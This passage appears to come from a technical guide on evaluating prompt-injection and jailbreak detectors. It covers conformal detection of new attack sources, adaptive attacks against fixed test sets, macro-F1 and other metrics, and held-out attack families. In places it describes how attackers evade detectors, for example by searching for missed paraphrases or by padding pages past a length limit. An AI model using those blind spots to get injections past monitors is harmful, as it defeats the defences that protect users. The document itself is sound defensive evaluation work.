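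Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use this idea to work out when a series of attack prompts comes from a new source. They define a source as one attack method used against one chatbot. For each known source, they measure how far a prompt's internal representation lies from that source's typical prompts, and compare the distance with those of n calibration prompts:

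p = (1 + the number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1)

If four of 99 calibration prompts are at least as far away as the new one, p is 5/100, or 0.05. If the new prompt comes from that source, it is equally likely to have any rank when all 100 prompts are ordered by distance. So p will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of distances.

This reasoning fails for a new source. Its prompts don't come from the same pool as the calibration prompts, so their p-values could nearly all be tiny or could look entirely ordinary. Similarly, a conformal method guaranteed to miss at most 5% of attacks from known sources could miss every attack from a new one. *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (2022) notes that the standard method gives no guarantee without exchangeability. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves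 a limit on how much of the guarantee is lost, but that limit depends on how much the new data differ from the old, which nobody can measure for an attack that doesn't exist yet.

Qian and colleagues use small p-values as a warning that a source is new. Their detector, Persist-3, averages −log p over the last ten prompts for each known source, so prompts that don't fit a source raise its average. Persist-3 raises an alarm if the lowest average, which belongs to the best-fitting source, stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. A second method, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the whole series of prompts instead of the last ten.

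The study held out each of eleven attack methods in turn and set the thresholds using only the known ones. In the main test, each series had 1,000 prompts and switched to the unseen source after the first 500. Over the remaining 500, Persist-3 detected the switch in 45.8% of cases (confidence interval 34% to 63%) and SR-DKW in 64.8% (49% to 79%). These rates are uncertain because there were only eleven attack methods. Neither detector raised a false alarm in 1,835 series from a single known source.

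New sources were detected more often the more they differed from known ones. Across the eleven methods, the correlation between detection rate and distance from the nearest known source was 0.98. Qian and colleagues prove that if a new source produces the same pattern of p-values as a known one, no detector that uses only those p-values can tell them apart. Missing such a source may do less damage, because an ordinary attack detector trained on the known source it resembles has a better chance of catching it, but they didn't test this.

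The researchers also added their methods to two existing detectors and replayed recorded attacks. After an alarm, every later prompt in the series went to a stricter review. With MTK, Persist-3 raised the share of successful jailbreaks that the system intercepted from 39.7% to 47.1%, and SR-DKW raised it to 49.7%. These figures assume that the review would stop the jailbreaks sent to it. The series contained only prompts from attack sources, so the results don't show how many ordinary users would have had their prompts reviewed. Qian and colleagues state that their theorems and tests don't cover a fully adaptive attacker, who watches the detector and responds to it.

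### Why a held-out score is not a lower bound

In recent tests, adaptive attacks have broken defences that had done well on fixed test sets, according to *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

Recall can drop in this way even if the fixed test has no faults. Recall on a fixed test is an average over texts that someone chose without knowing which ones the detector would miss, while an adaptive attacker looks for texts it misses. If attackers noticed that paraphrases usually got past the original invented filter and sent nothing else, its recall would drop from 0.866 to 0.20, even with the same filter and threshold.

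An attacker could also exploit the filter's misses within a single attack family. The filter missed 14 of the 700 character edits, or one in 50. An attacker who sent misspelled comments at random would need about 50 attempts on average to get one through, if the attempts were independent. If the attacker could then repost that comment, the filter's recall on the copies would be zero.

The improved filter's recall of 0.90 on held-out paraphrases is therefore closer to a maximum than a minimum against an attacker who can write paraphrases like those in the test. Such an attacker can expect at least one in ten to get through, and can do better by learning which ones work. Real attackers could do worse if they were careless, couldn't see whether a comment had appeared, or lost their accounts after a few flagged attempts. The held-out test doesn't measure these limits, which come from the attacker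 or the site.

Even if the filter caught all 100 paraphrases, its true miss rate on similar paraphrases could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The test would also contain no examples of methods its designers hadn't thought of.

### Why fixed tests are still useful

Although a held-out score guarantees little, one reason to compute it before trying adaptive attacks is that it takes less work. Once the texts exist, scoring a detector on them is easy, whereas an adaptive test has to run a new search against every defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* ran its adaptive attacks on only 40 cases because using the whole benchmark would have been too expensive. It chose those cases from ones that were already vulnerable, so the success rates don't apply to the whole benchmark.

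Fixed tests are repeatable, so two teams can run the same texts through two detectors and compare the results directly. The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill, time and number of attempts as well as on the detector, so a detector may pass because it is strong or because the attacker gave up too soon.

Fixed tests are most useful for exposing weak detectors. If a detector misses most of a held-out family, there is little reason to expect it to catch attacks designed to evade it. The detector that caught 10% of AutoDAN attacks, for example, was not facing an adaptive attacker. Fixed tests also take less work than adaptive ones, so developers can run them first and save adaptive tests for detectors that pass.

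## What macro-F1 measures

Macro-F1 is a popular choice when teams want a single number to compare two detectors on the same fixed test. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) surveyed 42 papers describing tasks at SemEval, an annual language-processing competition. Macro-F1 was the most common score, but only ten of the papers gave a formula for the score they used.

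### F1 for one class

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. To calculate it, take the reciprocal of each, average the two, and take the reciprocal of the result:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

Precision is TP/(TP + FP) and recall is TP/(TP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The two reciprocals therefore add up to (2TP + FP + FN)/TP, which gives

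F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The invented comment filter has 866 true positives, 90 false positives and 134 false negatives, so its F1 for attacks is 1,732/1,956, or 0.885.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies closer to the smaller of the two. The keyword rules that Shire and Kim tested had a precision of 1.0 but missed nearly every attack, with a recall of 0.035. An ordinary average of the two values would be 0.52, which looks passable, but F1 is 0.07.

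F1 also measures how much two groups of texts overlap. In the invented test, the filter flagged 956 comments and 1,000 comments were attacks, which add up to the 1,956 in the formula. F1 is twice the overlap (the 866 attacks the filter flagged) divided by that total. Dice and Sørensen introduced this measure in the 1940s. They did so independently, for use in ecology, according to Chicco and Jurman (2020) in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*.

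The F1 formula doesn't include true negatives, so F1 can be high even if a classifier gets every negative example wrong. Chicco and Jurman give an example with 91 sick patients (the positive class) and nine healthy ones. The classifier labels 90 of the sick patients and all nine healthy ones as sick, and its F1 is still 0.95.

Attack detectors can benefit in the same way if most of the test texts are attacks. About 73% of the texts in the data Goehausen and Sousa used are attacks, so a program that flagged every text would have an F1 of 84.4%, which is the baseline for their headline F1 of 97.4%.

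Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, considers F1 and related measures unsuitable in most contexts. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) treats the features of such measures as properties rather than shortcomings, and says the aim of the research decides whether they are appropriate. Ignoring true negatives makes sense for a search engine, because users don't care how many irrelevant pages it left out, but less sense for a detector that has to let benign texts through.

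### Averaging over the classes

Macro-F1 includes the benign texts by calculating F1 for them as well. For this calculation, a true positive is a benign comment that the filter let through, a false positive is a missed attack, and a false negative is a false alarm. The benign F1 is therefore 17,820/(17,820 + 134 + 90), or 0.988. Macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores of all C classes:

macro-F1 = (1/C) × the sum of the classes' F1 scores

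For the invented filter, this is (0.885 + 0.988)/2, or 0.937.

A program that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.90 on the same comments. Its F1 is 0 for attacks and 0.947 (18,000/19,000) for benign comments, so its macro-F1 is only 0.474.

That is close to what random guessing would achieve. Opitz shows that a random guesser's expected macro-F1 is at most 1/C for C classes, a value reached only when the guesser uses each label as often as it occurs in the data. On the invented test, flagging a random 10% of comments gives a macro-F1 of about 0.50, and tossing a coin for each comment gives about 0.40. With two classes, then, a macro-F1 of 0.6 is only a little better than guessing.

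An attack labeller has one class for each attack family and one for benign texts, and its macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for all these classes. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a three-class example in which a classifier labels 80 of 100 items correctly but finds only half the items in one small class. Its accuracy is 80% and its macro-F1 is 75.7%. The gap suggests that the classifier does worse on some classes than on others, but the results for each class are needed to locate the errors.

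### Other scores from the same counts

Several other scores combine the same counts differently. The last column of the table shows how many extra false alarms would cancel out the benefit of catching one more attack, starting from the invented filter's results.

| Score (invented data) | What it averages | Filter | Program that never flags | False alarms equal to one more caught attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
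| Accuracy, or micro-F1 | All texts equally | 0.978 | 0.900 | 1.0 |
| Weighted F1 | F1 of each class, weighted by class size | 0.977 | 0.853 | 1.1 |
| Macro-F1 | F1 of each class equally | 0.937 | 0.474 | 1.2 |
| Balanced accuracy | Recall of each class equally | 0.928 | 0.500 | 9.0 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | Not an average over classes | 0.873 | 0 (by convention) | 1.2 |

Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy both give the two classes equal weight, but they penalize errors very differently. Balanced accuracy divides missed attacks by 1,000 and false alarms by 9,000, so one missed attack lowers it as much as nine false alarms. Most of the change in macro-F1 comes from the attack F1, which a false alarm lowers almost as much as a missed attack does. On this test, tuning the filter for macro-F1 would trade missed attacks for false alarms at nearly the same rate as tuning it for accuracy.

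**Micro-F1** adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes before calculating F1. If every text has exactly one correct label and receives one label, each mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. Precision, recall and micro-F1 then all equal accuracy, the share of correct decisions. That makes micro-F1 the best choice if the test has the same mix of texts as real traffic and both kinds of error are equally harmful.

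**Weighted F1** is harder to justify. Opitz finds no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy and shows that an additional error can sometimes raise the weighted F1 score. *Model validation in machine learning* accepts it if the paper reports the class weights. Evaluators who want large classes to count for more could use accuracy instead, which is easier to interpret.

**Balanced accuracy** suits tests where the share of attacks is arbitrary, because adding more attacks of the same kind doesn't change the expected score. Opitz describes it as the chance of a correct answer if someone first picks a class at random and then picks a text from that class.

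Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing judges, which are classifiers that decide, for example, whether a chatbot's reply breaks a safety rule. Researchers use judges to compare how often different chatbots break the rules. If the true rates of two chatbots differ by Δx, a judge will on average measure a difference of

Δy = (recall − false-positive rate) × Δx

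The factor in brackets is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the most of any real difference. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 replies, of which 83 broke a rule. (The table adds the Matthews correlation coefficient, calculated from their counts.)

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
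| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.43 | 0.42 |

If one chatbot broke the rules ten percentage points more often than another, Judge A would measure a gap of about six points and Judge B a gap of about five. Judge A is therefore better for comparing chatbots, although it has the lower macro-F1. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75.2% of the time and macro-F1 70.7% of the time. The simulated judges had recalls and false-positive rates anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of them were worse than guessing. Balanced accuracy's advantage might differ among competent judges.

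At a company that blocks every flagged reply, Judge A would block 16 more violations than Judge B but also 64 more harmless replies, and only 32% of Judge A's flags would be correct. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) points out that balanced accuracy doesn't reveal low precision.

**The Matthews correlation coefficient**, or MCC, does take precision into account. It is the correlation between the true labels and the detector's labels:

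MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing gives 0 on average. For a detector that never flags anything, the formula becomes 0/0, which Chicco and Jurman set to 0.

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, split MCC into two parts. One is the sum of the two classes' recalls minus 1, and the other is the sum of their precisions minus 1. For the invented filter, these are 0.856 and 0.891. For any detector better than guessing, MCC is the square root of their product, so it is high only if recall and precision are both good. MCC is a reasonable choice if the test has a realistic mix of texts and an operator cares about the reliability of both labels. Chicco and colleagues warn that MCC changes with the share of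 positives, and suggest that ignoring it might be best if that share is arbitrary.

### Two formulas with the same name

*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) points out that researchers use "macro-F1" for two different calculations. One is the mean of the classes' F1 scores, as above. The other is the harmonic mean of the classes' mean precision and mean recall.

The two formulas often give similar results. For the invented filter, they give 0.9365 and 0.9367. In the three-class example from *Model validation in machine learning*, the mean of the F1 scores is 75.7%, while the other formula gives 77.1%.

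Opitz and Burst prove that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first. The two scores match only if precision equals recall within every class. The gap can approach 0.5 when the number of classes is even, and slightly less when it is odd.

As an extreme example, suppose a test contains 10,000 benign texts and one attack, and a detector flags the attack and 9,999 of the benign texts.

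| Class (invented data) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Benign | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |

The detector labels only two of the 10,001 texts correctly. The mean of its per-class F1 scores is 0.0002, but the F1 of its mean precision and mean recall is 0.50. Averaging precision and recall first combines the perfect recall on attacks with the perfect precision on benign texts, although the detector does badly on both classes. Random guessing also scores about 0.50 under the second formula, so a reader who knows this wouldn't be impressed, but one who expects the first formula could badly misjudge the detector.

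The choice of formula can also change a ranking. Opitz recalculated the scores of the leading systems in a 2017 SemEval task on sorting tweets by sentiment. Under the first formula, a system that shared the official first place scored 65.4, below the fifth-place system's 66.0. Under the second, it scored 66.8, above the fifth-place system's 66.1. Opitz also cites a team in a later competition that trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers used the other formula.

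Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the F1 scores because the other formula can give a detector a higher score for being heavily biased towards one label. They also ask researchers to state which formula they use.

Researchers also need to state what they averaged over. Goehausen and Sousa use "macro" for the mean F1 over source datasets, leaving out single-class datasets where F1 is undefined, so their macro score gives equal weight to each dataset rather than each class.

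### Is macro-F1 the right score for unequal classes?

Researchers often justify macro-F1 simply by saying that their classes are imbalanced. In Opitz's survey, 31 of the 42 papers gave no argument for their choice of score or used a stock phrase such as "As is standard". A fuller argument for attack detection would go like this:

1. The test contains many more benign texts than attacks.
2. Accuracy gives every text equal weight, so it mostly reflects performance on benign texts.
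3. Performance on attacks matters as much as performance on benign texts.
4. Macro-F1 gives both classes equal weight, however many texts each contains.
5. Macro-F1 is therefore a better summary than accuracy.

The first two statements are true of the invented test, and the program that never flags anything shows why they matter. The rest of the argument is open to several objections.

Giving the classes equal weight is a value judgement that can't be made from the data alone. The owners of a children's website might consider a missed abusive comment ten times as bad as a wrongly blocked one, while the owners of a political forum might worry more about blocking legitimate comments. Evaluators can at least report the F1 of each class next to the average. For the invented filter, readers would then see that the F1 for attacks is 0.885, lower than the macro-F1 of 0.937.

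Macro-F1 also depends on how many texts each class contains, despite the equal weights, because each F1 score includes precision, which changes with the share of attacks in the test. Opitz tests common scores for five properties. Balanced accuracy has all five, while macro-F1 lacks one: it can change when the class sizes change, even if the error rates within each class do not. Wanting to treat the classes equally is therefore at least as strong a reason to choose balanced accuracy as to choose macro-F1.

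This can affect which of the two judges someone would choose. Judge B had the higher macro-F1 when 8.3% of replies broke a rule. If half the replies had broken a rule and each judge had kept the same error rates, Judge A would have had a macro-F1 of 0.81 and Judge B 0.74. The invented filter's macro-F1 would fall to about 0.80 if attacks made up 1% of comments instead of 10%.

When attacks are very rare, the classifier with the best score may miss most of them. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (Holzmann, 2024) proves that as the rarer class's share of the data approaches zero, the recall of the best possible classifier under F1 or MCC becomes very small or even tends to zero. The proof doesn't cover macro-F1, but the attack F1 makes up half of a two-class macro-F1.

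Evaluators should therefore report the share of attacks in the test, along with recall and the false-positive rate, so that readers can recalculate the score for another mix of texts. Opitz also suggests rescaling the counts to make all classes the same size before calculating a score. For the invented filter, this means multiplying the attack counts by nine, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.928. Rescaled scores are easier to compare between tests, but they describe a site where half the comments are attacks.

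Macro-F1 also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error within a class. Each F1 formula counts false positives and false negatives only as a sum, so the score can't show which kind is more common. If the invented site's developers lowered the filter's threshold so that it missed 50 attacks instead of 134 but wrongly flagged 193 benign comments instead of 90, macro-F1 would still be 0.937.

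Site owners might strongly prefer one of these two versions. If a missed attack is five times as bad as a false alarm, the original version's errors have a weighted total of 760 (134 × 5 + 90) and the new version's have 443 (50 × 5 + 193). If both errors are equally bad, the original is slightly better, with 224 errors against 243. Publishing the four counts of the confusion matrix lets readers make this calculation with their own weights.

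A two-class macro-F1 also gives no separate weight to attack families, because it treats all attacks as one class. The second invented detector catches every paraphrase but misses more character edits, and its macro-F1 is also 0.937. The first detector's macro-F1 would have been 0.930 if it had missed every paraphrase and 0.961 if it had caught them all. Missing every attack in one family, rather than catching them all, can therefore lower macro-F1 by as little as 0.03.

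Recall has to be reported separately for each attack family to reveal this kind of failure. The first detector's family recalls are 0.98, 0.80 and, for paraphrases, 0.20. Their unweighted mean is 0.66, well below the overall recall of 0.866, because it counts paraphrases as much as the more common character edits. The low mean helps signal a problem but doesn't show which family is responsible.

An attack labeller's macro-F1 gives each family equal weight, because each family is a class. But it also falls when the labeller confuses two families, so it can't replace family recall when evaluating a detector.

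## Macro-F1 when a family is missing from training

Holding out an attack family doesn't change the detector's two classes, attack and benign. A held-out paraphrase still counts as an attack in the test, so the macro-F1 formula has no separate term for the missing family. The invented comment filter has a macro-F1 of 0.937 even though its recall is only 0.20 on paraphrases, the one family missing from its training.

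If evaluators try to solve this by calculating macro-F1 on only the held-out family and benign texts, the result depends heavily on how many benign texts they include.

### One family against the benign texts

The table tests the invented filter on its 100 paraphrases twice, first with all 9,000 benign comments and then with only 100.

| Invented data | With 9,000 benign comments | With 100 benign comments |
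|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases flagged | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Benign comments flagged | 90 | 1 |
| Recall | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False-positive rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| F1 for attacks | 0.190 | 0.331 |
| F1 for benign comments | 0.991 | 0.710 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.591 | 0.520 |
| Macro-F1 of a program that never flags | 0.497 | 0.333 |

The filter and its error rates are the same in both tests. The attack F1 is higher in the smaller test because there are fewer false alarms. The benign F1 is lower because the 80 missed paraphrases make up 45% of the comments that the filter lets through, compared with less than 1% in the larger test. The benign F1 falls by more than the attack F1 rises, so macro-F1 falls too. Yet the filter's lead over a program that never flags anything grows from 0.09 to 0.19, so a reader could use the same results to argue that the filter did better or worse in the smaller test.

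Leave-one-family-out testing creates this problem if the families differ in size and every round uses the same benign texts. If the filter had a recall of 0.20 on a family of 700 attacks, its macro-F1 against the 9,000 benign comments would be 0.633, compared with 0.591 for the 100 paraphrases. The larger family would look easier to detect even though the filter misses 80% of each.

Macro-F1 scores from different rounds are comparable only if the rounds have the same ratio of attacks to benign texts. Evaluators can report each family's recall and the false-positive rate at the same threshold instead of rescaling the counts.

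### A family without a class of its own

Holding out a family affects an attack labeller differently, because each family is one of its classes. A labeller trained without paraphrases gets every paraphrase in the test wrong, so its F1 for that class is zero. With n classes, including the unseen one, macro-F1 can be at most (n − 1)/n. This limit is 0.75 for the invented site, which has three attack families and a benign class. It would be 0.917 for the twelve-class labellers that Asthana and colleagues trained, if one attack were held out.

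The labeller also has to assign the paraphrases to other classes, which adds false positives to those classes. Suppose a labeller makes no other mistakes on the site's 10,000 comments. If it labels all 100 paraphrases benign, its macro-F1 is 0.749. If it labels them all word substitutions, its macro-F1 is 0.700, because 100 false positives lower the F1 of a class of 200 more than that of a class of 9,000. The site's owners would probably prefer the second labeller, which at least labels the paraphrases as attacks.

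Macro-F1 can leave out the missing class, depending on the software's settings. By default, the *f1_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, averages over every class that appears in the correct labels or the labeller's predictions, so it includes the paraphrases. An evaluator can instead list the classes to average. If the list contains only the three known classes, the labeller that labels every paraphrase benign scores 0.998 instead of 0.749 on the same predictions.

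A fairer test lets the labeller output "unknown" for texts that fit none of its known classes. It could do so whenever its highest class score falls below a threshold. The training data contain no "unknown" examples, so developers need other texts to stand in for them when choosing the threshold. They could hold out word substitutions from training as well, choose the threshold that best separates them from the known classes, and keep the paraphrases for the final test.

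For scoring, "unknown" becomes the correct label for every text from the held-out family. Suppose the invented labeller marks 60 of the 100 paraphrases as unknown and the other 40 as benign, but also marks 20 benign comments and ten word substitutions as unknown. Its F1 for the unknown class is 120/(120 + 30 + 40), or 0.63, and its macro-F1 is 0.90. Evaluators should also publish the two rates behind that F1. Here, the labeller correctly marked 60% of the unseen attacks as unknown and wrongly marked 0.3% of the other comments as unknown.

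An "unknown" answer can lower macro-F1 too much when every family in the test also appeared in training. If a labeller gets 9,999 comments right and answers "unknown" for one benign comment, the default settings add a fifth class with an F1 of zero, and macro-F1 falls from almost 1.00 to 0.80. In such a test, the evaluator should list only the four real classes. The "unknown" answer still counts as a missed benign comment.

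### Tests that contain only one class

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the held-out dataset may contain only attacks or only benign texts, as 11 of the 17 datasets in Fomin's study do. AdvBench, for example, contains 520 attacks and no benign texts.

Suppose a detector is tested on 520 attacks and no benign texts, and it flags 519 of them. Its F1 for the attack class is 1,038/1,039, or 0.999. The missed attack is a false positive for the benign class, which has no true positives, so the benign F1 is 0 and macro-F1 is 0.4995. If the detector flags all 520, "benign" appears in neither the correct labels nor the predictions. By default, scikit-learn then averages over the attack class alone, and macro-F1 is 1.00.

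One missed attack therefore halves the score from 1.00 to 0.50, but missing another 259 would lower it only to 0.33. A program that flags every text scores 1.00.

Changing the settings doesn't solve the problem. If the evaluator lists both classes, the benign F1 for a perfect detector is 0/0, which the documentation calls undefined. The function sets it to 0 with a warning unless the evaluator chooses another value or leaves undefined scores out of the average.

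| Setting | All 520 attacks flagged | 519 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Default, averaging the classes that appear | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Both classes listed, undefined F1 set to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both classes listed, undefined F1 left out | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The second setting removes the jump but gives a perfect detector a score of 0.50. The F1 for attacks alone is not useful on a dataset with only benign texts, because it is zero by default no matter how few false alarms the detector raises.

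For these datasets, evaluators should report recall if every text is an attack and the false-positive rate if every text is benign, along with the counts. Fomin effectively does this by reporting accuracy for each dataset and explaining that accuracy equals recall on the attack-only sets and one minus the false-positive rate on the benign-only sets.

Recall should still be reported with a false-positive rate measured at the same threshold. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tests prompt-shield, an open-source prompt-injection detector, on three collections of attacks and reports a "detection rate" for each. On one collection, the tool's hand-written rules caught 128 of 200 attacks and raised no false alarms. But that test included only eight benign prompts, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 31% at 95% confidence.

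### Averaging the rounds or pooling the counts

To get one number for the whole test, evaluators can calculate F1 in each round and take the mean, or add up the counts from all rounds and calculate F1 once. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (2010), Forman and Scholz showed that the two methods can give very different scores. They trained a text classifier in four-fold cross-validation on 1,504 texts, 15 of which belonged to the class it had to find.

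| Fold | Texts to find | Found | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 50% |

The mean of the four F1 scores is 69%. Pooling the counts gives an F1 of 58%, from 14 true positives, 19 false positives and one false negative. Averaging precision and recall over the folds before combining them gives 73%.

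In another example, the classifier flagged nothing in one fold, so it missed all four texts it should have found. The mean F1 was 67% with that fold counted as zero and 89% with it left out. Leaving it out removes the classifier's worst result, so evaluators should not treat such a fold as missing data.

Forman and Scholz tested which method is most accurate by simulating ten-fold cross-validation a million times with classifiers whose true F1 they had set in advance. Pooling the counts had almost no bias. Averaging the folds' F1 scores usually underestimated F1, because missing one more attack lowers a fold's score by more than catching one more raises it. For example, if a classifier catches two of a fold's four attacks with no false alarms, its F1 is 0.67. Catching a third would raise that by 0.19, while catching only one would lower it by 0.27. Averaging also favours classifiers that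 raise more false alarms, because they are less likely to flag nothing in a fold.

Forman and Scholz recommend pooling, but their simulation assumes that all the folds come from the same population and that the classifier is equally good on each. Under those assumptions, differences between folds are noise. In a leave-one-family-out test, the evaluator wants to measure how performance differs between folds.

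Suppose the invented site's developers hold out each family in turn and each retrained filter flags 90 of the same 9,000 benign comments:

| Held-out family (invented data) | Attacks | Flagged | Recall | F1 for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 700 | 420 | 0.60 | 0.694 |
| Word substitutions | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.513 |
| Paraphrases | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.190 |

The mean of the three F1 scores is 0.47, and the F1 from the pooled counts is 0.60. But the pooled counts include every benign comment three times. If the developers had used a different third of the benign comments in each round, with the same 1% false-positive rate, there would have been 90 false alarms in total instead of 270, and the pooled F1 would have been 0.66.

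None of these numbers is a good estimate for a new family. The pooled scores mostly reflect character edits, which make up 70% of the attacks, and the mean F1 still depends on the size of each family. The mean family recall of 0.43 at a 1% false-positive rate is easier to interpret because it weights each family equally and keeps false alarms separate. The recall for each of the three families should appear next to it.

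The same choice affects recall on whole benchmarks. Munirathinam reports a combined detection rate of 63.0% on 8,276 attacks from three collections, one of which supplies 72% of the attacks. The unweighted mean of the three collections' detection rates is 68.1%.

For AUC, Forman and Scholz recommend the opposite approach, calculating it in each fold and averaging the results. In one of their examples this gave 92%, while pooling the scores from all folds gave 80%. Fomin, who pooled the scores, couldn't have followed this advice for every dataset because AUC is undefined when a dataset contains only one class.

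### Why more texts don't replace more families

A large test can produce a precise estimate but give little information about performance on a new family. Fomin reports a leave-one-dataset-out AUC of 0.912 on Llama, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915. The interval is narrow because it is based on a sample of 105,034 texts, and it estimates how much the result would change with other texts from the same datasets. Accuracy on individual held-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, so the result on an eighteenth dataset could be far from the average.

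The detector caught about 75.4% of the 23,120 attacks in the six attack-only datasets. If each attack is treated as an independent observation, the 95% interval is 74.8% to 76.0%. If each dataset is treated as one observation, the six recalls have a mean of 73.2% and a standard deviation of 21 points, and the 95% interval for the mean is much wider, roughly 51% to 95%.

For k families with n texts each, the variance of the mean recall is approximately

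τ²/k + v/(kn)

where τ is the standard deviation of true recall between families and v is the average of r(1 − r) over the families' recalls r. The second term shrinks as evaluators add texts, but the first shrinks only as they add families. Suppose τ is 0.2 and v is 0.2. With five families of 20 texts, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 0.10. Using 100 times as many texts from the same five families reduces it only to 0.09, while testing 20 families of 20 texts reduces it to 0.05.

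Evaluators can estimate this uncertainty by resampling whole families:

1. Draw k families at random from the k tested, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep the results for all the texts in each chosen family together.
3. Calculate the mean family recall.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

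To compare two detectors, evaluators should use the same draw of families for both and record the difference between their scores for each draw. Otherwise, families that are hard for both detectors may obscure the difference between them.

The July 2026 revision of Munirathinam's study shows how little a small number of families can establish. The test has 50 business documents, such as emails and meeting notes, 30 of which contain an injected instruction. Without its machine-learning classifier, prompt-shield caught 22 of the 30 attacks and flagged two of the 20 clean documents, so its F1 for attacks was 0.815 and its macro-F1 was 0.80. The table adds a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions based on small counts, to each family's published result.

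| Family | Attacks caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 6 of 6 | 61% to 100% |
| Role hijack | 6 of 6 | 61% to 100% |
| Tool abuse | 6 of 6 | 61% to 100% |
| Instruction override | 3 of 6 | 19% to 81% |
| System-prompt extraction | 1 of 6 | 3% to 56% |

These intervals support a real difference between the first three families and system-prompt extraction, but they don't show which of these groups instruction override belongs with. They are also probably too narrow, because the 30 attacks come from only eight templates. At least two of the five families must have only one template, so six successes in such a family could come from the same wording repeated in six documents.

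Munirathinam gives an approximate margin of 15 percentage points for a proportion measured on 30 cases. A Wilson interval for the overall recall of 73% runs from 56% to 86%, while resampling the five families gives an interval from 40% to 100%. The upper end of the resampled interval is crude because about 8% of the draws contain only the three families with perfect recall. Resampling so few families can also make the interval too narrow, so it is best read as a sign that the test can't establish recall on a sixth family.

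The documents were new to Prompt-shield, but the attack families weren't held out in the sense used here. The tool already had rules for system-prompt extraction and instruction override, the two families with the lowest recall. The attacks used a conversational tone that matched the surrounding document. The tool's component for finding sudden changes in writing style caught none of the 30 attacks, although it had scored an F1 of 1.000 on synthetic documents made with knowledge of how it worked.

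That component flagged two clean documents, both among the test's four clean wiki pages. False-positive rates can therefore vary as much between sources of benign text as recall does between attack families, so evaluators should also resample benign texts by source.

### Failed and refused answers

A detector sometimes gives no usable answer. A language model, for example, may refuse, reply in the wrong format or receive a text that is too long. Evaluators must decide how to count these cases, and their decision can change the score more than the choice between two detectors.

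In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test whether models can find injected instructions in web pages, using a benchmark of 9,175 pairs of pages that are identical except that one contains an injection. They state that they exclude failed, refused and malformed answers from the scores, except where they explicitly count refusals as flags.

They report both versions for Claude Fable 5.1, a language model from Anthropic, because it refused so many pages. When it received the pages as HTML, it refused 42.0% of those with an injection and 18.2% of the clean ones. The table adds a third version for a system that lets a page through when the model refuses. This version, the recalls and the macro-F1 scores are all calculated from the published rates.

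| Treatment of refusals | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 for attacks | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90.1% | 6.5% | 90.4% | 0.92 |
| Counted as flags | 94.3% | 23.6% | 86.6% | 0.85 |
| Counted as not flagged | 52.3% | 5.3% | 66.3% | 0.72 |

Leaving out the refusals gives the best F1, but an operator couldn't do this in practice, since the browser has to either show the page to the agent or block it. It also lowers the share of pages with an injection from half of the full test to about 41% of the pages the model answered. On HTML, the model ranks third by F1 if refusals are left out and eighth if they count as flags.

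Other exclusions can be just as selective. Jev 1.13, another detector in the comparison, has no valid result for 11.65% of the HTML pages because they exceed its length limit. Its published score therefore covers only pages within that limit, and an attacker could try to evade the detector by making a page longer.

Leaving out texts that a detector fails to process can also distort family recall. Suppose the invented filter failed to process 60 of the 100 paraphrases and flagged 20 of the remaining 40. Its recall would be 0.50 if the developers left out the failures, but 0.20 if they counted them as misses because the site published every comment the filter couldn't process. Evaluators should count failures as the operator's system would handle them, and report how many there were in each attack family and among the benign texts.

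## Precision and recall when attacks are rare

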